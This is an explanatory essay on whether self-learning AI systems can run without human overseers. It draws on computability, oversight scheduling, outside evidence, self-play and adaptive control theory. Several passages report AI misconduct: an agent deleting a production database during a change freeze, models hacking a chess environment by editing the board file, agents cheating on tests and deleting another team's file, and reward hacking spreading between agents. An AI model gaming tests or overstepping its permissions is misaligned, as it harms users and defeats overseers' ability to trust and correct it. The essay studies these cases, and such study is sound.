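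The theorem doesn't give people an advantage either. A person who studied the agent above might not know whether $P$ will stop. Li and colleagues note that a solver would need abilities beyond those of any computer, and that a separate argument would have to show that people have them. Their paper opens with Turing's distinction between the "ingenuity" needed to follow rules and the "intuition" needed to accept a new extension of a formal system as valid, but neither proof uses this distinction.

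The theorem also applies only to deterministic systems with unlimited memory over an unlimited future, and it rules out only a procedure that works for all of them. Over any fixed number of steps, simulation is enough to check a system. Earlier writers used similar reasoning to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the core of that argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and disputes the conclusions drawn from it.

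Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that the impossibility concerns arbitrary programs. Designers can instead start from parts that provably have the property they want, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Alternatively, they can add a filter that tests each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default, which works for any model that is certain to finish its computation. The mail provider could put a fixed rule behind its spam filter that prevents it from deleting mail from anyone in the user's address book. The spam filter could then retrain every night without losing that property, provided that its updates can't alter the rule, but the rule guarantees nothing about other mail. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining what the test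 should accept.

Checking a network without such a filter can be much harder. A network that accepts $L$-bit inputs has $2^L$ possible inputs, which at 300 bits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods avoid checking every input, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Großmann adds that such results describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

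A verifier can also return "unknown" when it can't decide a case. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko take this approach in *Proving Program Termination*, while still requiring every answer the tool does give to be correct. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, their method handles many real-life programs without solving the halting problem. An operator with a similar tool for goals could refuse to run any system the tool can't classify. This would exclude some good systems but wouldn't let a bad one through.

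The strongest reply is that a learning system keeps changing after somebody has checked it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers a rule by which systems rewrite themselves. If the rule can turn some safe program into an unsafe one, then under certain technical conditions no algorithm can decide, for every starting program, whether the next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. Adding a second AI as supervisor does not solve the problem, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would need a supervisor of its own. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system, and that a system without a lasting certificate may still be safe.

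Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in concluding that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. The theorem again covers all starting programs at once, while the spam filter with a fixed rule keeps one guaranteed property even as it changes. Gumbau Mezquita would say the fixed rule sacrifices the unrestricted self-modification that general intelligence requires. A learner that installed only rewrites it could prove safe would make the same sacrifice. The disagreement is about whether a useful learner needs the freedom to rewrite its own safeguards, and computability theory can't settle that.

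### How often to check

Li and colleagues conclude that, since complete certification in advance is impossible, oversight has to check during operation. This doesn't follow for a system built to be verifiable, and they exempt such systems themselves. For the rest, they offer a rule for spacing the checks. They divide a task into steps, such as a coding agent's cycle of editing, testing and retrying. If each step is correct with probability at least $p$, given that all earlier ones were, then $L$ steps in a row are all correct with probability at least $p^L$. The designer chooses a target $\tau$ below which this figure must not fall. The longest permissible stretch between checks is then

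$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the fraction is about 13.5, so there may be 13 steps between checks. With $p = 0.99$, there may be 68. The target matters just as much: at $p = 0.95$, raising $\tau$ to 0.9 reduces the stretch to two steps.

A task of 100 steps with $p = 0.95$ needs eight checks at this spacing, including one at the end. Suppose each check leaves correct work alone and repairs faulty work with probability $q = 0.99$. A stretch of 13 steps is entirely correct with probability at least 0.513. The chance that it is still wrong after the check is therefore at most $0.487 \times 0.01$, or about 0.49%. Over eight checks, the chance of at least one such failure is at most

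$$1 - (0.513 + 0.487 \times 0.99)^8 \approx 3.83\%$$

The same model gives only 0.99% for a single check after all 100 steps, but the two figures measure different things, because 3.83% includes failures that a later check repairs. Li and colleagues warn against using them to rank the two schedules. The comparison also assumes that one check can repair 100 steps of work as dependably as 13, which seems doubtful. Some mistakes also do serious harm before the next scheduled check. A coding agent from the company Replit, for example, deleted a production database without authorisation during a freeze on changes. Li and colleagues therefore want an extra check before any serious irreversible action, whatever the formula gives.

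The formula is less reassuring for a system that never stops learning. If $q$ stays at 0.99, the bound on the probability of at least one failed check reaches about 50% after 142 checks, or some 1,850 steps, and keeps rising towards 100%. Both $p$ and $q$ also have to be measured in deployment, and a learner that changes itself can change them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that an agent can pass today's tests while becoming harder to correct tomorrow. In the formula, $q$ would then fall, but the tests might not reveal this until a correction failed.

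### Who may change the goal

A person doesn't have to make any of these checks. Once somebody has set the standard, applying it only takes the right information, which a machine can have. Automating the checks is also practical because AI produces more work than people can review. Li and colleagues cite Google's figure that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve.

Li and colleagues argue that changing the standard takes authority as well as information. If the mail provider's software infers from a million clicks that newsletters should count as spam, it may be right about users' behaviour, but it can't adopt that definition on the provider's behalf. Li and colleagues connect this authority with responsibility. In one of their cases, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that customers could apply for a discount after travelling. The airline tried to blame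 the chatbot, but a tribunal held the airline responsible for a policy it had never adopted.

Holding authority doesn't require constant supervision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes oversight in which people set norms and limits before a system starts, including the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to them. Li and colleagues sort tasks into five tiers according to what people have to contribute and when:

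| Tier | Examples | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Proof checking, reconciling payments | A specification and a reviewed verifier, both fixed in advance; few or no checks during the run |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Recommendations, sorting content | Correct labels for regular samples, plus continuous monitoring |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Autonomous driving, long-running agents | Spaced checks, checks before irreversible actions, automatic safeguards, and people for exceptions |
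| 4. Goal-generating | Research agendas, public policy | The principal's decision on the goal, with AI as adviser |
| 5. Requiring an answerable person | Medical sign-off, court decisions | A final human signature where the rules demand one |

One job can belong to several tiers. A coding agent's program either compiles or doesn't (tier 1), but sampled tests check only part of its wider behaviour (tier 2), and a long series of edits needs intermediate checks (tier 3). If the customer hasn't decided what the program should do, the job also falls into tier 4. A tier 5 signature is a formality unless the signer has the evidence and time to judge the work and the power to refuse.

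The word "ineliminable" in the paper's title depends on the claim about authority, which neither theorem supports. A database can supply a missing fact, and the halting problem gives no reason to prefer a person to a machine. Li and colleagues themselves call the question of who may revise a goal normative. They also limit their conclusion to AI systems that serve human purposes and define the principal as a person or institution, so it is close to a truism that people or institutions must authorise the goal. That may well be the right arrangement, but the case for it has to come from ethics, law and politics.

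Even the legal part of that case is open to dispute. *The Responsibility Anchor* (He, 2026) argues that the law needs something that can bear responsibility before it needs a person. In this view, a sanction can work on an entity if the entity's ability to act depends on something the sanction can take away, such as a licence or an account. This test doesn't depend on whether the entity is conscious. If the paper is right, an AI system could in principle answer for its actions. That wouldn't entitle it to choose its own goals, but it would weaken the argument that only people can hold authority because only they can be held responsible.

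Giving people authority over the standard may also fail to keep it outside the learning loop. Großmann separates the normative problem of choosing a target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want, and adds a third problem, that the target can change over time, partly because of the AI system itself. If a spam filter hides newsletters for a year, users may stop expecting to see them. The provider might then ask its users, find that few miss the newsletters, and change its definition of spam to match what the filter already does. People entitled to set the standard would have approved the new one, but the filter's behaviour would have led them to it.

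## The case that the loop needs outside evidence, not an overseer

Zenil and colleagues are concerned with where a system's evidence comes from, and think the system may run unattended indefinitely as long as something it doesn't control can prove it wrong. A thermometer or a proof checker can provide that check, although neither has authority over anything. A spam filter's users are no longer an independent check if the filter can change what they expect. Problems arise when the learner supplies its own training targets, evidence and evaluator, because a rising score may then mean only that the system has become more self-consistent.

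Outside evidence doesn't have to be human writing either. A large collection of real text corrects very little if it repeats what the model has already learned, while one failed experiment can overturn a theory. Zenil and colleagues also point out that models now produce proofs, programs and hypotheses so easily that the bottleneck is now deciding which of them are right. More human readers would help with that, and so would a machine that runs the programs.

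### Three kinds of loop

Suppose a program forecasts tomorrow's temperature. In a closed distributional loop, the program writes forecasts and its successor is trained to imitate them. If the forecasts are always two degrees too warm, the successor's will be too.

In what Zenil and colleagues call an externally evaluated loop, the program still generates all the forecasts, but they are scored against thermometer readings, and training favours the closest ones. In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system writes down an explicit rule, for instance that air cools by about 6.5°C per kilometre of height. It uses the rule to predict the temperature on a mountain where nobody has measured it, then takes a reading there.

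All three loops could use the same neural network, and none needs a person while it runs. A mechanism-seeking learner can correct itself more with each measurement, because it can look for measurements where two rival rules predict different results. But Zenil and colleagues warn that a system may choose experiments that could never contradict its favoured theory. It would then have plenty of outside evidence, none of which would correct its errors.

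### How little outside evidence can be enough

It might seem that outside evidence must make up some minimum share of what a system learns from. Zenil and colleagues show that this isn't so in a simple model. Let $Q_t$ be the learner's distribution over outputs in round $t$, $P$ the outside distribution that it should match, and $\alpha_t$ the outside share of the update:

$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

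Subtracting $P$ from both sides gives

$$Q_{t+1} - P = (1-\alpha_t)(Q_t - P)$$

so each round multiplies the remaining error by $1-\alpha_t$. After $t$ rounds, the fraction of the initial error that is left is

$$\beta_t = (1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1})$$

Since $1-\alpha \le e^{-\alpha}$, the factor $\beta_t$ is at most $e^{-(\alpha_0+\dots+\alpha_{t-1})}$. If the outside shares sum to infinity, the initial error vanishes, even if the shares tend to zero. If the sum is finite and no single share is 100%, some of the error stays forever, because from some round on the remaining shares add up to less than a half, and together they remove less than half of the error still left.

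Two schedules show the difference. With $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)$, the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and most of the product cancels:

$$\beta_t = \frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+1}$$

This tends to zero. With $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)^2$, the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only about 0.64. Each factor splits into two, because $1 - \frac{1}{(t+2)^2} = \frac{t+1}{t+2}\cdot\frac{t+3}{t+2}$, and both parts cancel separately:

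$$\beta_t = \frac{1}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{2} = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

This tends to 1/2, so half the initial error survives. For the model that misspells "accommodate" a third of the time, learning from outside text that always spells it correctly, the two schedules have these effects:

| Rounds completed | Latest share, first schedule | Misspellings | Latest share, second schedule | Misspellings |
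|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16.7% | 25% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 10% | 3.3% | 1% | 18.3% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.33% | 0.01% | 16.8% |
| No limit | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | tends to 16.7% |

The first schedule is fairly ordinary. A developer follows it by keeping all the outside data and adding an equal batch every round, with the learner's starting state counted as one batch. After 99 rounds, the starting state makes up one hundredth of the total. The share of new evidence shrinks only because the old evidence accumulates.

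Finite samples add random noise, which can also move the learner away from $P$. Zenil and colleagues show that the error still vanishes under the additional condition that the expected number of outside examples per round, $N_t\alpha_t$, grows without limit. Under the first schedule, a sample of $N_t = (t+2)^2$ examples is enough. The first round then has 4 examples, about 2 from outside, and the 99th has 10,000, about 100 from outside.

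The result depends on $P$ being correct and staying the same. If spammers changed their wording after 99 rounds, a filter on the first schedule would need another 100 rounds to halve the resulting error. A constant outside share of 10% would halve it in seven. If $P$ keeps changing, correction gets slower and slower as the outside share shrinks towards zero. The model also leaves out proof checkers, whose verdicts can correct even a learner that wrote all of its own training text. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, nobody has established the minimum rate of outside signal that sustains improvement in practice.

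### An experiment with hidden rules

Zenil and colleagues compared learning with and without outside evidence on 48 hidden rules that each generate a fixed string of zeros and ones. They took 12 rules from each of four families in a set of 11,250. The rules in one family just repeat a pattern. The researchers chose cases in which the opening bits fit more than one rule.

The learner started with the first eight bits and added one bit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. In closed self-training, the new bit came from whichever rule the learner currently favoured. In a second version, the true rule supplied a bit from a random unseen position. In a third, the learner chose which bit to ask about, picking the one its leading candidates disagreed on most. The researchers then tested how well each version predicted a further 64 bits, where guessing would get about half right.

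| Source of each new bit | Accuracy | Rules identified exactly | Average rounds to identify a rule (15 if never) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's own favoured rule | 0.538 | 2.1% | 14.69 |
| The true rule, random position | 0.990 | 87.5% | 7.25 |
| The true rule, position chosen by the learner | 1.000 | 100% | 5.04 |

The gap in accuracy is large but not very surprising. On average, 44 of the 11,250 rules fit a given eight-bit opening, and the closed learner never received another true bit to tell them apart. The other two versions received up to 14 more bits, all of them correct, which one can't expect from a real instrument.

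In all three versions, the learner's favoured rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, in every round. A monitor that looked only for contradictions would therefore have found none in the closed learner, even though it predicted little better than chance. No person judged the bits in the successful versions, so the experiment also supports the claim that accuracy can come from evidence without an overseer, at least in a small world with no noise.

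A related experiment limits how much one can conclude about the need for new evidence, because it shows that more computation can bring out what old evidence already implies. The learner saw only 16 bits but could consider progressively longer rules. An equal-weight average of all the rules that fit those bits reached an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.544 for a small neural network trained only to predict the next bit. More computation helped only to a point, since no method identified more than 37.5% of the rules.

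### Self-play in Go and chess

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess without studying any human games. Its neural network at first chose moves almost at random. AlphaZero then played against itself, searching ahead from each position, and adjusted the network to better predict which moves the search preferred and who won. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) credit it with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play both games. David Silver helped develop AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the reinforcement learning textbook that places rewards outside the agent.

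Zenil and colleagues don't count AlphaZero as a closed system, even though it generated all its training games itself, because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed whatever the network does. The program could keep improving without any outside information beyond the rules, since everything there is to know about good chess follows from them. It needs only time to work it out and a scoring rule that its own updates can't change. A weather forecaster without outside information would soon have nothing left to learn from, because tomorrow's temperature doesn't follow from any rules it has.

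The player must also be unable to tamper with the scoring. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for them to beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, in some cases by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The rules of chess were the same as for AlphaZero, but these models could rewrite the record of the game.

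### Answers that a machine can check

Mathematics offers a standard almost as firm as the rules of chess. In a formal proof language, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a proof checker tests each step regardless of how confident the author was. Silver and Sutton describe how DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

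A proof checker is especially useful for surprising results because it tests only whether the steps follow. A reviewer who judges an argument by its plausibility may reject a correct proof of something that few experts believed.

Other checks are weaker. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely by rewarding correct answers, without showing it how to reach them. A correct answer can come from faulty reasoning, so the reward may reinforce that reasoning too. Checks on programs fall somewhere in between, because a computer can measure exactly how fast a program runs, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

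### Rewards from experience

Silver and Sutton want to extend this way of learning beyond games and proofs. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. A person can supply a grounded reward by reporting whether a cake tasted good, but an expert's rating of a recipe no one has baked doesn't count.

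They argue from history that an agent trained to reason like people of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and one trained to reason like people of 300 years ago might have used Newton's. People moved past these explanations through experiments rather than better imitation. In a talk in Heidelberg reported by Physics World, Silver likewise argued that giving a machine what humans already know leaves open the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

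A measured outcome can still be the wrong thing to reward. Suppose an assistant meant to improve a user's fitness is rewarded for lowering their resting heart rate. Beta blockers, a common type of heart medicine, would lower it without making the user fitter. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user adjust the reward. A neural network combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a single score, and the user's feedback changes how it combines them. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise those goals when someone games them.

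This proposal brings human judgement back into the loop, because users decide what counts as fitness and can correct the agent when it pursues something else. That makes them limited overseers. Silver and Sutton accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents which act alone for long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. The design also relies on honest feedback, because an assistant that learned to satisfy its users by flattering them would score highly on the one signal meant to correct it.

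### Somebody chose the rules

People set the standards for these systems. They invented chess, wrote the axioms and decided which theorems were worth proving. Critics can raise this as an objection, but it doesn't show that a learner needs an overseer. Nobody had to supervise AlphaZero's games to keep its definition of winning from changing. Li and colleagues accept this point for proof checking in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, where they put it in the tier that needs few or no checks during a run.

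The objection has more force when the specification contains a mistake. Suppose someone wants a theorem about numbers between 5 and 10 but types the condition as "greater than 10 and less than 5". No such number exists, so any claim about all such numbers is vacuously true, and a sound checker will accept a proof of it. A learner rewarded for accepted proofs could collect rewards from this error indefinitely. Zenil and colleagues list wrong specifications among the ways an independent evaluator can fail.

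Another program could catch this mistake by looking for a number that meets the condition. But it couldn't determine whether "between" was meant to include 5 and 10 unless someone had specified that. Outside evidence can show that a specification is empty or contradictory, but someone has to ask its author whether it expresses what they wanted.

### When the learner games the test

A fixed test also invites reward hacking, because a learner can try many times to find a weakness in it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these averages ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8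 Flash.

The scores in between also vary widely. Two Claude models from Anthropic cheated in 4.1% of runs, the four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for one of these Claude models runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than beating a test. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

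These figures describe finished models, not models in training, and they show that a high rate of cheating isn't inevitable. But even a low rate can cause trouble in a learning loop, because training reinforces whatever passes the test. Suppose a learner attempts a task 1,000 times and cheats successfully in 8 of them. If it also solves the task honestly 500 times, fewer than 2% of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If the task is so hard that it succeeds honestly only 4 times, two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are cheats. A fixed test is therefore most dangerous on tasks the learner can barely do, which are also the ones where it has most to learn. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

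Catching a cheat may not be enough either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

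For a system that learns through a shared memory, a correct verdict therefore solves only part of the problem. If other agents can still read the rejected work, they may learn the trick and ignore the label marking it as rejected. Whether to delete the work or restrict it to agents that need it is a design decision that outside evidence doesn't settle.

Test designers can also try to make cheating easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into a standard set of coding and computer tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on human inspectors or language-model judges, both of which can be unreliable. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to search its evaluation records for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. Planted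 loopholes have a similar limit, since an agent can still go undetected if it uses a loophole nobody planted.

### When the test itself has to improve

Medicine and physics don't have a final standard, as chess does, so a system that does open-ended research in such fields has to invent new measurements as it goes. Zenil and colleagues see this need to improve the evaluator as the main difficulty for self-improvement across many fields. The more of its own evaluation a learner designs, the more easily it can seem to improve by making the test easier.

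A mail provider would face this problem when it replaced an outdated test sample for its spam filter. If the filter chose the messages for the new sample, it might pick those it found easy, and its error rate would fall even though the filter was no better. The provider could guard against this by running the old and new filters on both samples. Similarly, a laboratory can check a better thermometer before relying on it. The new thermometer should agree with the old one wherever the old one works, and it should read 0°C in melting ice.

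Zenil and colleagues ask for the same thing in general terms. A system may revise its evaluators, but each revision must be subject to "constraints that are not simultaneously rewritten to guarantee success". They state this requirement without offering a proven method for meeting it, and they suspect that meeting it will become harder than generating improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that proof is possible when a system measures improvement by a bounded score and considers a finite number of proposals. The system can then check every proposal and be certain which ones score higher, but that certainty doesn't extend to whether a new score would be better.

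Speed also creates pressure to give up outside evidence. Silver and Sutton note that drug trials take time, however good the AI that designed the drug, and they think this may naturally slow self-improvement. A laboratory in a hurry could replace some of the trials with a simulator. Silver and Sutton accept measurements from a materials simulator as a grounded reward, which is reasonable while the simulator rests on physics that others have tested. But if the learner also writes the simulator and adjusts it between trials, the experiments will increasingly confirm what the learner already assumed.

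## The case from control theory that stability can be built into the loop

Accurate outside evidence can still make a learner worse if the learner reacts to it too strongly or too late. Someone in a cold shower may feel no change for ten seconds and keep turning the tap until the water scalds, then turn it too far the other way, even though they judged the temperature correctly throughout. Control engineers have faced this problem in learning machines since the 1950s, and for some of them they can prove that learning will never make the machine unstable. If such proofs covered self-learning AI, designers could build reliability into the learning loop, and nobody would have to supervise it.

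This case concerns adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while they run instead of keeping the ones an engineer chose. That makes them self-learning systems, though they usually have far fewer parameters than a modern neural network. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the early interest in them to autopilots for fast aircraft, which fly in conditions too varied for fixed settings to suit them all. Industry has since used adaptive controllers in ships' autopilots, cement mills, glass furnaces and paper machines.

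### The MIT rule

Many adaptive controllers compare the real system, which engineers call the plant, with a reference model, a set of equations for how the plant ought to respond to commands. The difference between the two is the error $e$. In 1958 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed adjusting a controller setting $\theta$ by what became known as the MIT rule:

$$\dot\theta = -g\,e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial\theta}$$

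The dot stands for the rate of change over time, and $g$ is the learning rate. The rule is a form of gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks. It moves the setting in whichever direction reduces the squared error.

This works if a change in the setting affects the error at once. In an aircraft, the control surfaces take time to move and the aircraft takes time to respond. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the rule can become unstable when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting is long enough. A correction for a nose that is too high may then take effect when the nose is already too low, and push it lower still.

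A low learning rate helps, but how low it has to be depends on the size of the commands. Doubling a command roughly doubles both the error and the derivative in the formula, so the setting changes about four times as fast. A controller that was stable in gentle manoeuvres may therefore become unstable in violent ones.

### A proof of stability in one dimension

In the 1960s, engineers began to design learning rules so that they could prove the system would remain stable. They used a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, in which they look for a quantity that can't increase as the system runs, much as a marble released in a bowl can't roll higher than where it started. If they find one that grows with the size of the errors, the errors can't grow without limit.

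Let $x$ be the rate at which an aircraft's nose is rising. In a simplified plant, it follows

$$\dot x = ax + u$$

where $u$ is the effect of the control surfaces and the engineer doesn't know $a$. If $a$ is positive, any disturbance grows by itself unless the controller counteracts it. The reference model describes the response that the engineer wants to a command $r$:

$$\dot x_m = -a_m x_m + r, \qquad a_m > 0$$

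The controller applies $u = -kx + r$, where $k$ is the gain, the strength of its reaction to $x$. With the ideal gain $k^* = a + a_m$, the plant would behave exactly like the model, but the controller can't calculate $k^*$ without knowing $a$. It therefore learns $k$ from the error $e = x - x_m$ by the rule

$$\dot k = g\,e\,x$$

Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

$$\dot e = -a_m e - (k-k^*)\,x$$

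The first term shrinks the error, and the second appears because the gain is wrong. Now take

$$V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2g}(k-k^*)^2$$

which is zero only when both the error and the gain are right. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = e\dot e + \tfrac1g (k-k^*)\dot k = -a_m e^2 - (k-k^*)\,ex + (k-k^*)\,ex = -a_m e^2$$

The learning rule was chosen so that the two terms containing the unknown $k^*$ cancel. What remains is never positive, so $V$ can't increase. Both $e$ and $k$ therefore stay within limits, and if the command does too, the error tends to zero.

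Suppose $a = 1$, $a_m = 2$ and $g = 1$, and the controller starts with no error and a gain of zero. The ideal gain is 3, so $V$ starts at 4.5. The error can then never exceed 3 in either direction, and the gain stays between 0 and 6, even though the aircraft is unstable at the start and the controller is not given the value of $a$.

Nobody could calculate $V$ during the flight, because it contains the unknown $k^*$, so the assurance comes entirely from the proof. Li and colleagues argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a monitor may be unable to certify a running system from its record. The proof makes that certification unnecessary here, provided that the aircraft obeys the equation.

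### How a small disturbance makes the gain drift

Real aircraft also meet gusts. Suppose a disturbance $d$, never larger than $D$, is added to the plant's equation. The same calculation now gives

$$\dot V = -a_m e^2 + e\,d$$

When the error is larger than $D/a_m$, the first term still dominates and $V$ falls. When the error is smaller, $V$ can rise, and the proof then gives no bound on the gain.

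The gain can in fact grow forever. If the pilot commands level flight, $r$ and $x_m$ are zero, so $e = x$ and the learning rule becomes $\dot k = g x^2$. A square is never negative, so the gain can only go up. Under a constant disturbance, $x$ settles near $d/(k-a)$, and the gain follows

$$\dot k \approx \frac{g\,d^2}{(k-a)^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k - a \approx (3\,g\,d^2\,t)^{1/3}$$

With $g = d = 1$ and time in seconds, $k-a$ reaches 10 after about five and a half minutes and 20 after about 44 minutes. Random sensor noise also pushes the gain up, even if the noise averages to zero, because its square has a positive average.

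This drift is hard to notice because performance improves while it happens. As $k-a$ rises from 10 to 20, the error halves. In the simplified plant the gain could keep rising indefinitely without harm, but a real aircraft's control surfaces respond with a delay, so a high enough gain makes the aircraft oscillate.

Chee, Oveissi and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation*, found that the gains of a small four-propeller drone kept drifting after it had learned to follow its route acceptably. In test flights, the adaptive autopilot followed the route better than one with fixed gains, but without protection against drift it also developed rapid oscillations in pitch. Measuring only the drone's distance from its route would not have revealed these oscillations.

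### Remedies and what they cost

Chee and colleagues used a dead zone, a range of small errors in which the controller stops learning. In the one-dimensional example, the range must extend to at least $D/a_m$, so that $V$ can rise only while the gain is fixed. With $D = 1$ and $a_m = 2$, learning stops once the error is below 0.5, and the gain, which would otherwise rise forever, stops at about 3. However, an error of up to 0.5 may remain, and the engineer needs to know $D$, since a gust stronger than expected can start the drift again.

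Each of three dead zones suppressed the drone's oscillations, and the drone still followed its route about as well as before. The simplest one, which ignores small errors and passes on larger ones unchanged, gave the least drift and the most stable flight. It would have been the least attractive mathematically, because its output jumps suddenly at the edge of the range of errors it ignores.

Another remedy, projection, confines the gain to a range chosen in advance. If the engineer knows that $a$ lies between 0 and 1, the ideal gain lies between 2 and 3, and the controller needs no others. Every gain in that range keeps the aircraft stable, so drift within it does little harm. But if damage raised $a$ to 4, the controller would need a gain above 4 to stabilise the aircraft, and projection would prevent it from learning one.

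Sigma-modification adds a constant pull towards zero:

$$\dot k = g\,(e\,x - \sigma k)$$

The change in $V$ then contains the extra term $-\sigma k(k-k^*)$, which becomes strongly negative when the gain is far too high. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare this pull on the gain to regularisation in machine learning, which penalises large parameters. But the pull continues even when the gain is right. With $g = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the gain would fall from 3 to 1 in about 110 seconds of calm flight, and below 1 the aircraft is unstable again. The next disturbance would then grow until the error was large enough to restore the gain. To reduce this problem, engineers can multiply the pull by the size of the error, so that it fades in calm conditions, or pull the gain towards their best guess of the right value instead of towards zero.

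*Robustness of the combined model reference adaptive control* analyses all of these changes for a controller that also estimates the plant's parameters, and finds that each makes the controller robust to bounded disturbances. With each change, however, the error either no longer tends to zero, as the original proof guaranteed, or does so only if the engineer's prior knowledge is correct.

### Right behaviour with the wrong parameters

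Even without disturbances, the proof doesn't show that the controller learns the right gain. If the pilot commands level flight and the aircraft settles, $x$ becomes zero and the gain stops changing, even if it's wrong. In the example with $a = 1$, it might stop at 2 instead of 3. The error then stays at zero until the pilot next commands a climb, when the aircraft responds half as fast as the reference model.

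When a system has more than one parameter to learn, constant activity isn't enough either. Suppose a program has to learn the prices of apples and pears, which cost 30p and 70p, but sees only the total price of bags with one of each. It may settle on 50p for both. It would then predict the price of those bags correctly, but would predict £1 for two apples instead of 60p.

Engineers call the missing condition persistent excitation. Let $\phi$ be the list of quantities that the unknown parameters multiply, here the numbers of apples and pears. The inputs are persistently exciting if there are a length of time $T$ and a positive number $\alpha$ such that, from every starting time $t$,

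$$\int_t^{t+T} \phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau \;\ge\; \alpha I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This means that within every period of length $T$, the inputs must vary enough to reveal every combination of parameters. Sarker, Gaudio and Annaswamy (2020), in *Parameter Estimation Bounds Based on the Theory of Spectral Lines*, restate the standard result that under this condition, and without noise, the estimates converge to the true values exponentially fast. Without it, the prediction error can vanish while the parameters stay wrong.

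Providing that variety can conflict with keeping the system steady. In NASA's Learn-to-Fly project, an uncrewed aircraft learns a model of its own aerodynamics in flight, starting from a guess that may be very inaccurate. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2021), in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models*, describe how the system moves the control surfaces in small oscillations to measure their effects. An adaptive controller is meant to keep the aircraft stable, but in simulation, when it suppressed the disturbances too well, the system could not identify a model. The flight tests also had a human safety pilot, who took off and landed the aircraft by remote control.

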